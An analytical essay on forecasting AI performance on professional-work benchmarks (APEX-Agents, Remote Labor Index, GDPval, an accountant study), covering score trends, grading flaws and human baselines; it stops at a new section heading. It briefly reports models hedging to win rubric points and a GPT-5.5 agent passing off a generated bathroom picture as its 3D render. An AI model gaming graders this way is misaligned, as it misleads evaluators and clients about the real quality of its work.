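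Claude Fable 5.1 led the first version 1.1 leaderboard with 68.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% by October, and in mid-November Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 84.2% (±4.3 points). The largest jump in the top score, 25 points, came between Opus 5 in the summer and Fable 5.1 in September. Comparing the scores of models tested on both versions can help show how much of that jump came from the new test.

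Mercor has published version 1.1 scores by field for some older models in *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* and its companions for consulting and law. None of the three gives the version, but their scores for Claude Opus 5.5 average 73.5%, exactly its overall score on the version 1.1 leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

| Model | Pass@1 on version 1.0, all fields | Pass@1 on version 1.1, by field |
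|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | Banking 0.9%, consulting 0.0%, law 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6%, later withdrawn | Banking 11.9%, consulting 19.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43.3% | Law 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% | Banking 66.6%, law 70.0% |

The new version changed different models' scores by different amounts, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model from OpenAI, averages 4.4% over the three fields, almost the same as in January. Opus 5 gained more than 20 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell sharply, to an overall score of 33% at most. This upper bound assumes a law score of 67.8%, because its actual law score is missing from the table but wasn't among the top five, so it can't have been higher. The right correction for the January and February leaders depends on how much they hedged and how often they would have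 looked through the emails.

Partial-credit scores show a similar pattern for strong models. GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 67.9% in law and 67.3% in consulting on the older leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. On version 1.1, the same model has 88.9% in law and 75.2% in consulting, which is 21 and 8 points higher.

This makes it hard to judge how accurate the February projections were. The two lines through release dates gave 63% and 69% for mid-November, which look much too low next to the published 84.2%. On version 1.0 they look too high, because they had already reached 47% and 50% by the start of July, and Opus 5, released later, led with only 43.5%. The log-odds line through leaderboard dates gave 99% for mid-November, and the straight line through the same dates had passed 100% in early August.

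Foody's forecast has the same problem. Going from 29.8% in February to 50% in December requires a gain of about 1.8 points a month, and the top score on version 1.0 was almost exactly on that pace when Mercor retired that version. Judged by the current leaderboard, his forecast was far too low. *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an implementation of the tasks by the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis, offers a partial check. Its top model, Qwen4 Max, scores 59.1%, which would mean that models have already passed Foody's 50%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash is second with 47.1%, close to the score that Mercor withdrew, so this implementation probably still rewards hedging to some extent.

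Comparisons within version 1.1 are more reliable. The top score rose 15.6 points in about ten weeks, from 68.6% to 84.2%, on the same tasks and with the same judge. The published margins of 4.9 and 4.3 points imply a margin of about 6.5 points on the gain, so the gain is too large to be sampling noise. It also did not depend on one company, since Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.1%. This is strong evidence of rapid progress on these tasks in the autumn, but it covers only ten weeks, and the scores are already high enough that the unknown ceiling would affect any projection from them.

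### Solving the same task every time

In September, GPT-6 Astra had the best Pass^4 on version 1.1, at 56.3%. It failed at least once in four attempts on the other 44% of tasks. A firm that runs a task once doesn't know whether that attempt failed, so someone has to check the result.

Models seem to have become more consistent relative to their overall scores. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had a Pass@1 of 37.7% on version 1.0 and solved 28.1% of the tasks on all four attempts (Pass^4), about three-quarters of its Pass@1. It failed 51% of the tasks on all four attempts and had mixed results on only 99 of the 480. GPT-6 Astra's Pass@1 in September can't have been above the leader's 68.6%, so its Pass^4 was at least 82% of its Pass@1. The comparison is rough because the versions differ and a model with a higher score has less room to be inconsistent.

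Bennett and colleagues trace some of the inconsistency to whether a model searched the project's messages. A model would find the deciding detail there in one run and pass, then fail the next run because it didn't look. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did so in only about 15%, even though the instructions told them that the files might hold relevant context. When Kimi K3 did search, its Pass@1 on the task rose by 29.7 points. This failure has little to do with knowledge of law or finance, and developers could perhaps fix it quickly. The score would then jump, and a forecaster who treated that jump as a growth rate would greatly overestimate future gains.

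Mercor has published no pass rate for people on APEX-Agents. It has measured junior accountants, but on simplified tasks from a different benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). An 84% score could therefore be above or below what a good associate would get in the same two hours, and the parity prediction remains untested on this benchmark. Mercor says in its guide to AI for corporate lawyers that senior lawyers still outperform AI agents on precise legal work, but the guide gives scores only for AI models.

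### The maker also sells the training data

Mercor's main customers are the companies whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $10 billion in the autumn of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It offers more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks. In *Off-the-shelf data*, Mercor lists APEX-Agents among the products and tells buyers that the world's top AI labs use the same datasets.

Mercor's own experiments show how much such data can raise the score. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes how a partner company, Applied Compute, trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 Mercor tasks from 50 simulated projects. None of the tasks or projects were in the benchmark. Training nearly doubled the model's initial Pass@1 of 3.8%, with a threefold gain in law. *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (Mercor, 2026) describes a follow-up in which a newer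 version of the model, trained on about 2,000 tasks, placed first in law and fourth overall.

The model never saw the test, so this isn't contamination. But the training tasks came from the same company as the test, in the same format and with the same kind of rubric. A model can learn from them to read tax law more carefully, but also what tends to score well on a Mercor rubric. Foody and colleagues describe one example of plainly better legal work. The original model accepted a company's records at face value and declared it compliant with tax rules, whereas the trained one read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments and found that one shareholder had been overpaid. Only tasks from an unrelated source could show how much of the overall gain came from improvements like this. The same question applies to every frontier score on the leaderboard, because outsiders don't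 know which companies bought which training data.

Ordinary contamination is also possible, because Mercor built version 1.1 from tasks it had already put online in January. Mercor has written new tasks for several older benchmarks by other organisations, which helps detect contamination, but it hasn't done so for APEX-Agents.

The conflict of interest doesn't push the scores in one obvious direction. Low scores suggest that companies need more expert data, and rising scores suggest that the data works, so either can help Mercor sell data. The company's handling of the hedging counts in its favour, because it found the fault, withdrew a record it had recently publicised and explained in detail what had gone wrong. Its openness also lets sceptics rerun the test. But Mercor decides which models to test, when to revise the tasks and which old scores to keep, and a forecaster who uses the leaderboard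 relies on all of those decisions.

Bennett and colleagues defend the revision by quoting Terminal-Bench's author, who says that benchmarks are software "and we should maintain them like software". They are right in this case. If Mercor had left version 1.0 alone, the top scores would increasingly have measured models' willingness to hedge, and a smooth trend in those scores would have been worse than a broken one. The break is a problem for anyone who needs a long series, but it is avoidable. Forecasters most need version 1.1 scores for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that set the first records. At three attempts per task, that takes 1,440 runs, compared with the 30,720 Mercor did for the original paper.

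## The Remote Labor Index: a slow start that misled

Unlike APEX-Agents, the Remote Labor Index has used the same set of projects from its first score to its latest. In October 2025, the best AI agent matched the paid professional on 2.5% of those projects, and every score published in the first eight months was below 5%. A straight line from the October score through February's would have reached about 9% by November 2026, but the record by then was 41.3%.

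### Freelance projects with a professional's work to compare

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built the index mostly from work that freelancers had already done for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The index has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

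The AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but evaluators who fail nearly every project would mostly agree by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. The figure therefore doesn't show how well evaluators agree about the few projects that pass, which determine the score.

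### The scores and how testers got them

The published percentages all match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so anyone can work out how many each model passed.

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects passed | Scaffold and budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Original set-up, up to $30 |
| November 2025 (model release) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Not given with the score |
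| February 2026 (model release) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic, up to $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Not given with the score |

Scale AI runs the human evaluations, but the agents now work under more generous conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July round, in which each agent had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results. Since the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 only in Claude Cowork, the scores can't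 show how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from better models.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model in June. Of those, 35 passed. The final 15.8% means 3 of the remaining 22 also passed.

The November score comes from a table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which doesn't list who ran the test or which scaffold they used. The result appears to be official, because a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), gives the same 41.3% for the index's own leaderboard on 10 November. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) dates the model's announcement to 9 November and reports a 20% price cut.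 If the testers kept a fixed dollar budget, it would have bought a quarter more work than with Fable 5.1.

### From six projects to ten

The record rose from 2.5% to 3.75% with Opus 4.5 and to 4.17% with Opus 4.6, a total gain of four projects. The first and last scores have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the total gain of 1.7 points has a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

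Comparing the agents project by project wouldn't have helped much. Even in the most favourable case, where Opus 4.6 repeated all six of Manus's successes and added four, the agents would differ on only four projects. If they were equally capable, all four would favour the same agent by chance one time in eight.

About 14 weeks separate the end of October from Opus 4.6's release on 5 February, and another 2.8 intervals of that length lead to 9 November. Extending the October and February scores by both straight-line methods gives these forecasts:

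| Method | Forecast for 9 November 2026 | 95% range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percent | 9% | −2% to 20% | 41.3% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 16% | 0.7% to 84% | 41.3% |

Both central forecasts were far too low. The straight line in percent did worse, because the result was more than 20 points above its range for sampling error. The log-odds range included the result, but it also included almost every other score, so a forecaster using it couldn't have told whether an AI would fail nearly every project or complete most of them.

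### What forecasters expected

People betting on the index in February expected much faster progress than either line. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31* is a play-money prediction market on the best official score by the end of 2026. On 7 February, its prices implied these probabilities:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
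| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50–60% | 7% |
| 60–70% | 6% |
| 70–80% | 5% |
| 80% or more | 4% |

The traders' median forecast was about 30%. The straight line in percent reaches 10% by 31 December and the log-odds line reaches 20%, so traders must have relied on something other than the index's short record. They still underestimated the rise, but they gave a score of 40% or more about a one-in-three chance, which was a respectable forecast when no model had yet passed 5%.

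The market may not settle on the leaderboard figure. Its rules require the AI's work to cost no more than paying people to reach the same level, and a budget like Fable 5's $150 is only $50 below the median price of a project. A stronger model could also set a new record before the year ends.

Manifold took the question from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and forecasts about AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the survey while it was still open and so gives no median for the answers. The survey closed on 25 January, so respondents made their forecasts before Opus 4.6 came out.

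### Why scores near zero hide progress

The record rose only from 2.5% to 4.17%, a gain of 0.53 in log-odds, because it was at the flat bottom of the S-curve. The same gain starting from 50% would have taken the score to 63%.

All-or-nothing grading makes the bottom of the curve even flatter. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client will accept it only if all ten are good enough, and an agent has the same independent chance of getting each part right. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% lifts the agent's success rate on whole projects from 0.1% to 0.6%, about one extra project in 240. Raising it from 80% to 90% lifts the success rate from 11% to 35%. Real projects don't fit this model exactly, but an agent can improve a great deal before a client would accept any more of its work.

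A score of 2.5% also doesn't show whether the other 97.5% of projects failed narrowly or hopelessly. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in the caption to their first results that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" AI agents' capabilities, but the automation rate couldn't support the word "far". Some of the failures that Scale AI lists look fairly easy to fix. Of the failed projects, 35.7% had incomplete deliverables and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. A critic that opens the files before submission could catch many of these.

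Mazeika and colleagues expected that automation rates near zero would hide progress, so they added a second measure, an Elo rating like those used in chess. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project and choose the better one, even if no client would accept either. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. On this measure, newer frontier models consistently ranked above older ones while the automation rate was still close to zero. This was a good reason to doubt that the flat automation rate meant no progress, but it couldn't show when the rate would start to rise, because nobody knew how much better the work had to become before clients would accept it.

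Forecasts based on Epoch's common ability scale have the same problem. GPT-5, at 150 on that scale, passed 4 of the 240 projects. To estimate the ability at which a model would pass half of them, a forecaster also needs the benchmark's slope, and four successes provide almost no information about it. The halfway point would be about 169 with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and 201 with WeirdML's 0.08. At 14 points a year from August 2025, the frontier would reach 169 around the end of 2026 and 201 in spring 2029. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* puts Fable 5.2 at 173.4 on the scale, and the model's 41.3% score implies a halfway point between about 175 and 178. The early estimate of 169 was much closer than 201, but the early scores gave no reason to choose it.

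More frequent testing would have helped, but human evaluation is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, with its threshold set to match the 3.3% rate that human evaluators gave a group of earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well, so its scores could show progress, but a trend built from them would have risen much too early. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge can overrate work. The agent supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator in place of a render of its crude 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice.

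### Projecting the steep part into 2027

By July, the Center for AI Safety was describing the trend as exponential in its newsletter, *AISN #76*. In November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, the center said that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate is accurate for the past year, in which the score rose sixteenfold, or four doublings, in just over twelve months. When the score is near zero, steady growth in its log-odds is almost the same as exponential growth in the score. The two diverge as the score rises, and the score can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%.

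| Date | Straight line in percent | Straight line in log-odds | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 67% | 72% | 104% |
| July 2027 | 92% | 91% | 262% |
| November 2027 | 118% | 97% | 660% |

The first two methods extrapolate from the rise from 15.8% in July to 41.3% four months later. That gain is more than six standard errors, so it was almost certainly real. If we account only for sampling error, the log-odds forecast for November 2027 has a misleadingly narrow range of 89% to 99%.

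The slope depends on one model, Fable 5.2. The next best scores on the November leaderboard were Opus 5.5's 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%. Without Fable 5.2, a line from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 gives a November 2027 forecast of 38% if extrapolated in percent and 44% in log-odds. Including Fable 5.2 raises the log-odds forecast by 53 percentage points.

It is also unclear how general the improvement was. Thezvi calls the rise on the index a "large and important gain" but lists many other tests on which Fable 5.2 barely beat Opus 5.5, such as the coding test CursorBench, where it gained two points. One of the large gains was on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, where the score with tools rose from 65% to 83%. Anthropic also describes the model as its best for 3D, hardware and motion design. Since the index contains a lot of design work, better 3D skills may explain part of the jump. If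 so, the next gain will have to come from other kinds of project, where progress may be slower.

The highest realistic score is also unknown, because the leaderboard has no entry for a second freelancer doing the same projects. A competent one would surely lose some comparisons with the original freelancer, so a score of 80% might already match another professional's.

### Which projects remain unsolved

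Fable 5.2 completed 99 of the 240 projects and failed the other 141. In an analysis from the launch, when the best agent had six successes, Scale AI said that successes were concentrated in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. That analysis doesn't cover the projects Fable 5.2 completed.

The July examples show more clearly what goes wrong. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Fable 5 also failed to produce an acceptable animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and its floor plan and bathroom renders fell short. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects are still those with many files that must be consistent, such as a 3D model of a house that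 has to look right from every side. It adds that programming work often fails too, although the Center for AI Safety lists coding among the kinds of long work that models can finish in minutes.

How long a job takes a professional is a poor guide here to how hard it is for AI. In July, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as jobs got longer. The models still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, even though a skilled person can do both quickly. This data therefore doesn't support a forecast that AI will take over short jobs first and long ones later.

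Mazeika and colleagues excluded freelance projects from the index if they required talking to the client or if their results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily check it on their web platform.

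## GDPval and the accountants: two measures of human level

The Remote Labor Index does not establish what score would count as human level. GDPval and a small study of accountants both measured people as well as AI. GDPval's graders compare an AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one, while the accountants took the same test as the AI. AI had passed human level on GDPval by December 2025. It had done so on the accountants' test in the spring of 2025, though nobody knew this until October 2026.

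### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives. The OpenAI team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Half of these take a professional five hours or more.

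Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster on *GDPval* (2026) shows one of the benchmark's tasks. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a branded PDF guide to booking the club's lodgings and supplies two Word documents with the steps and screenshots.

Each task comes with a professional's finished work, which is the standard the AI has to match. According to Epoch AI, an average of five people contributed to each task, and each task went through several rounds of review. The professional's work is therefore probably better than what the same person would produce on a busy day.

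A model attempts each task three times, and three people who work in the occupation grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A grader seeing a task for the first time needs 109 minutes on average. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### From 48% to 71% in three months

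In September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that scores had risen "roughly linearly", but that trend covered only OpenAI's models. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 38.8%. Tejal Patwardhan expected the trend to continue, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*.

The scores rose much faster than that. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 projects 46% for mid-December 2025, and a straight line in log-odds projects 48%. On 11 December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, as judged by human experts. With 220 tasks, the standard error on that score is about 3 points, so chance can't explain why it was more than 20 points above both projections.

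Some of the jump came from better tools, as OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacked. In the original paper, a change of prompt had already raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points, as much as three months of progress on the earlier trend. The prompt told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them, which also eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

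The December announcement gives the results in three ways. The last column below is the difference between the first and third.

| Model | Wins or ties | No ties allowed | Clear wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 67.6% | 60.0% | 14.1% |

More than half of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking came from ties. The AI's work may have become harder to tell apart from a professional's, or the graders may have become readier to call a tie. Either way, the choice of measure affects when a model passes 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking is well above 50% on wins or ties and just below it on clear wins. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default, so its readers could see a later date for parity than OpenAI's readers.

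The 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro is the highest score that OpenAI has clearly attributed to human judges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported higher win-or-tie rates in April, 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but its description of the result doesn't mention human judges. The two lines from 2025 would have reached 53% and 58% by then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* left GDPval out of its table of professional tests.

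Scores from automated graders don't belong in this series. OpenAI built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with people less often about OpenAI's strongest models, where forecasters most need accurate grades, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same public tasks but publishes Elo ratings, not a win-or-tie rate against professionals.

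OpenAI published the prompts and files for those 220 tasks online, so later models may have trained on them. Newly written GDPval tasks can help check whether they did.

### What passing 50% means

A win-or-tie rate of 50% doesn't mean the AI completed half of the tasks correctly, since both pieces of work in a comparison could be good or both poor.

Ties count in the AI's favour, so parity is a win-or-tie rate above 50%. If 21% of comparisons were ties, as with GPT-5.2 Thinking, two equally good workers would each have a rate of about 61%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was well above that, so the conclusion that it had passed these professionals still holds.

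Nothing special happens at 50% for an employer. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the AI's version isn't good enough. If w is the AI's win rate, the expected time is:

AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

A professional takes 404 minutes on average to complete a GDPval task, and reviewing the AI's work takes 109. GPT-5 produced its work in a few minutes, 90 times faster than a professional. But if a professional reviews the AI's work and redoes the task when it falls short, GPT-5's win rate of 39% makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. The process would be 1.28 times faster at a win rate of 50% and about 2.3 times faster at 85%. It starts to save time at a win rate of roughly 28%, which OpenAI's models had passed well before anyone announced parity.

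The average also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts examined a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work as unfit for use, including 3% that would be catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23%, they thought GPT-5 had done better than the professional. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's. If the sample was typical, about 18% of everything GPT-5 produced was unfit for use and one piece in 55 was catastrophic. A firm might accept the first rate but not the second. The experts didn't rate the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it's unclear how much better people are at avoiding catastrophic mistakes.

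Graders also often disagreed. They agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, while coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Suppose every comparison had a right answer and each grader independently got it wrong 18% of the time. Two graders would then agree about 71% of the time, an AI whose work was always better than the human's would score 82%, and one whose work was always worse would score 18%. Assuming a fixed error rate is too simple, since GPT-4o scored below 18% and GPT-5.5 scored above 82%. Graders presumably make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is much better. But grading errors still pull very high and very low scores towards 50%, and barely change scores near 50%. They therefore have little effect on when AI passes 50%, but they make its later lead look smaller.

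Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's strengths included layout and the look of its slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client may reasonably care about both, but an AI can gain several points by making tidier slides without improving the analysis in them. The occupations that need plain text also differ from those that need slides or spreadsheets, so part of the gap between formats may be due to differences in the work.

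Finally, GDPval gives the AI nearly all the information it needs. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on talking to people, using proprietary software or knowing things nobody has written down. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 also did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours. Its results, like other models', declined steadily as tasks got longer, whereas on the Remote Labor Index longer jobs were no harder for AI.

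### An accounting test built to be hard

The accountant study grew out of a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, a finance software company. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month, when accountants check that the books agree with invoices, bank statements and other records. The rubrics average almost 14 criteria per task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best mean score, 56.4%, but its Pass@1 was only 9.5%. On 58% of the tasks, no model met every criterion in any of its eight attempts.

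In one public sample task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did much of the work but missed the main error. A law firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense, though it should have treated them as money advanced on a client's behalf. The model found the right bills and ledgers but never opened the document that sets out the rule. Because the ledger and the accounts both showed a balance of zero for client advances, it treated them as consistent. Its work met 11 of the 24 criteria.

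Mercor started with 599 candidate tasks, but frontier models scored too high on them to be told apart, so it kept only the tasks from the ten companies on which three leading models scored lowest. As with APEX-Agents, this selection lowered the first scores. By November, the top mean score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%, but Mercor had cut the test to 100 tasks, so the 15-point difference from July doesn't measure progress.

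### Twelve accountants take the test

For the study Barton published on 1 October 2026, Mercor hired 12 US-licensed certified public accountants and gave them simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. Each accountant had to search a company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual scores from zero to around 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but a person could not improve on the model's score of 100% alone. Barton estimates that each criterion Claude met cost $0.21, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the median US wage.

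Licensed professionals averaged only 37%, but the people who wrote the tasks had expected low scores, predicting 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Barton calls the participants junior, although they averaged about five and a half years' experience. They did slightly better than predicted if they count as junior and much worse if they count as mid-level.

The task writers originally set out to defeat AI models, and they kept adding realistic but easily missed requirements. These built on one another, so overlooking one number could make most of the later answers wrong. Such tasks are hard for a person who skims a file at the end of a long session, but they suit a model that can read every file closely and follow instructions exactly, once it is good enough to avoid these mistakes.

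The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. In a real job, someone who closes the same company's books every month already knows which supplier bills late and which spreadsheet is out of date. Barton acknowledges that the missing context made the tasks harder, and that the study didn't test client communication or asking the right questions.

The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 beats these accountants at these tasks under these conditions, because the gap is very large. It is weaker evidence about accounting tasks in general, because it included only four. A model that could fully solve half of all such tasks would solve all four in a random set about 6% of the time.

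### How the baseline moves the date of parity

Mercor also ran older models on the study tasks. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that August. When models reach human level depends on which human score one chooses.

| Human standard | Score | When AI passed it, by model release date |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' expectation for a junior accountant | 30% | By spring 2025 |
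| Average of the 12 accountants | About 37% | Spring 2025 |
| Authors' expectation for a mid-level accountant | 55% | By August 2025 |
| Best attempt by any of the 12 | About 90% | Between August 2025 and summer 2026 |

The tasks and AI scores are the same in every row, but the date moves by several months to more than a year. A steady trend in log-odds would produce shifts of about this size. Going from 37% to 90% is a log-odds gain of 2.73. That would take about 15 months at the pace of the hypothetical benchmark used earlier, which rose from 20% to 30% in a quarter.

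AI passed the people Mercor measured on these tasks around 2025. A forecaster who assumed that a competent person scores 100% would have expected parity about a year later, in 2026. This mistake is easy to make because benchmark charts usually end at 100%, which looks like the human level when the chart has no human baseline.

Conditions can also raise the baseline. Before releasing APEX-Accounting, Mercor asked independent experts to solve 20 of the full, unsimplified tasks from scratch, using only the prompt and the company's files. Their answers differed from the official ones on just 3 of 276 criteria, all in the same task. That is about 99% agreement, compared with the 12 accountants' baseline of 37%, on tasks that should be harder. Mercor was looking for faulty tasks, not measuring how a typical accountant performs in an afternoon, so 99% isn't a human baseline in the usual sense. But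 it shows that experts can do this work almost perfectly under some conditions, and that the 12 accountants' scores don't mark the limit of human ability.

The scoring rule matters just as much. None of the 12 accountants' attempts scored 100%, so their Pass@1 would be zero, and a model that completed a single task would have scored higher. The experts who checked the full tasks matched every criterion on 19 of 20 tasks (95%). Claude Fable 5's Pass@1 on the full benchmark is 9.5%, which is above the accountants' zero and far below the experts' 95%.

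Whether an AI reaches human level also depends on how much it can spend on each task. Benchek and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 different budgets for the same 160 tasks, and its mean score rose from 11.8% with up to $1 per task to 55.2% with up to $50. If people had averaged 37% on those tasks, the model would have been far below human level on the small budget and well above it on the large one.

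Another accounting test used different people and a more routine job. Digits, which sells accounting software, asked outsourced accountants and AI models to process 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Five general-purpose models beat the accountants for the first time, according to Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark*. Digits' own product came first, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. A claim that "AI beats accountants" could refer to either study.

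A parity forecast therefore has to specify the people, the conditions and the measure before anyone can check it. Julian Schrittwieser's forecast that a model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026 came true a year early if GDPval's win-or-tie rate is the test. That is a success for a forecast based on trends, but it doesn't settle Mustafa Suleyman's broader claim about most or all professional tasks, because GDPval covers clearly specified work that a person can hand over in one message. An employer that judges AI on the employer's own work, as Epoch AI later did, may use yet another standard.

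Most of the benchmarks so far offer even less to check a parity forecast against.

| Benchmark | What the AI's work is compared with | Score for people doing the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | An expert's rubric | None published |
| APEX-Accounting | An expert's rubric | None for the full test; 12 accountants on four simplified tasks |
| GDPval | One professional's finished work | None for a second professional |
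| Remote Labor Index | The original freelancer's finished work | None for a second freelancer |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index at least include a human standard in every comparison. OpenAI could measure how often another competent person meets GDPval's standard by hiring a second professional for each of the 220 tasks and having three graders compare the new work with the original. This would cost about $136,000 at the GDPval paper's estimates of $361 per task and $86 per review, though professionals as experienced as GDPval's would probably charge more.

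## Harvey's legal benchmark and Agents' Last Exam: grading without partial credit

On the accounting test, the best model in July 2026 met more than half of the criteria but completed fewer than one task in ten. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built a legal benchmark with over four times as many criteria per task, and the gap there was wider. The best model that month met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks.

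### One missed criterion fails the task

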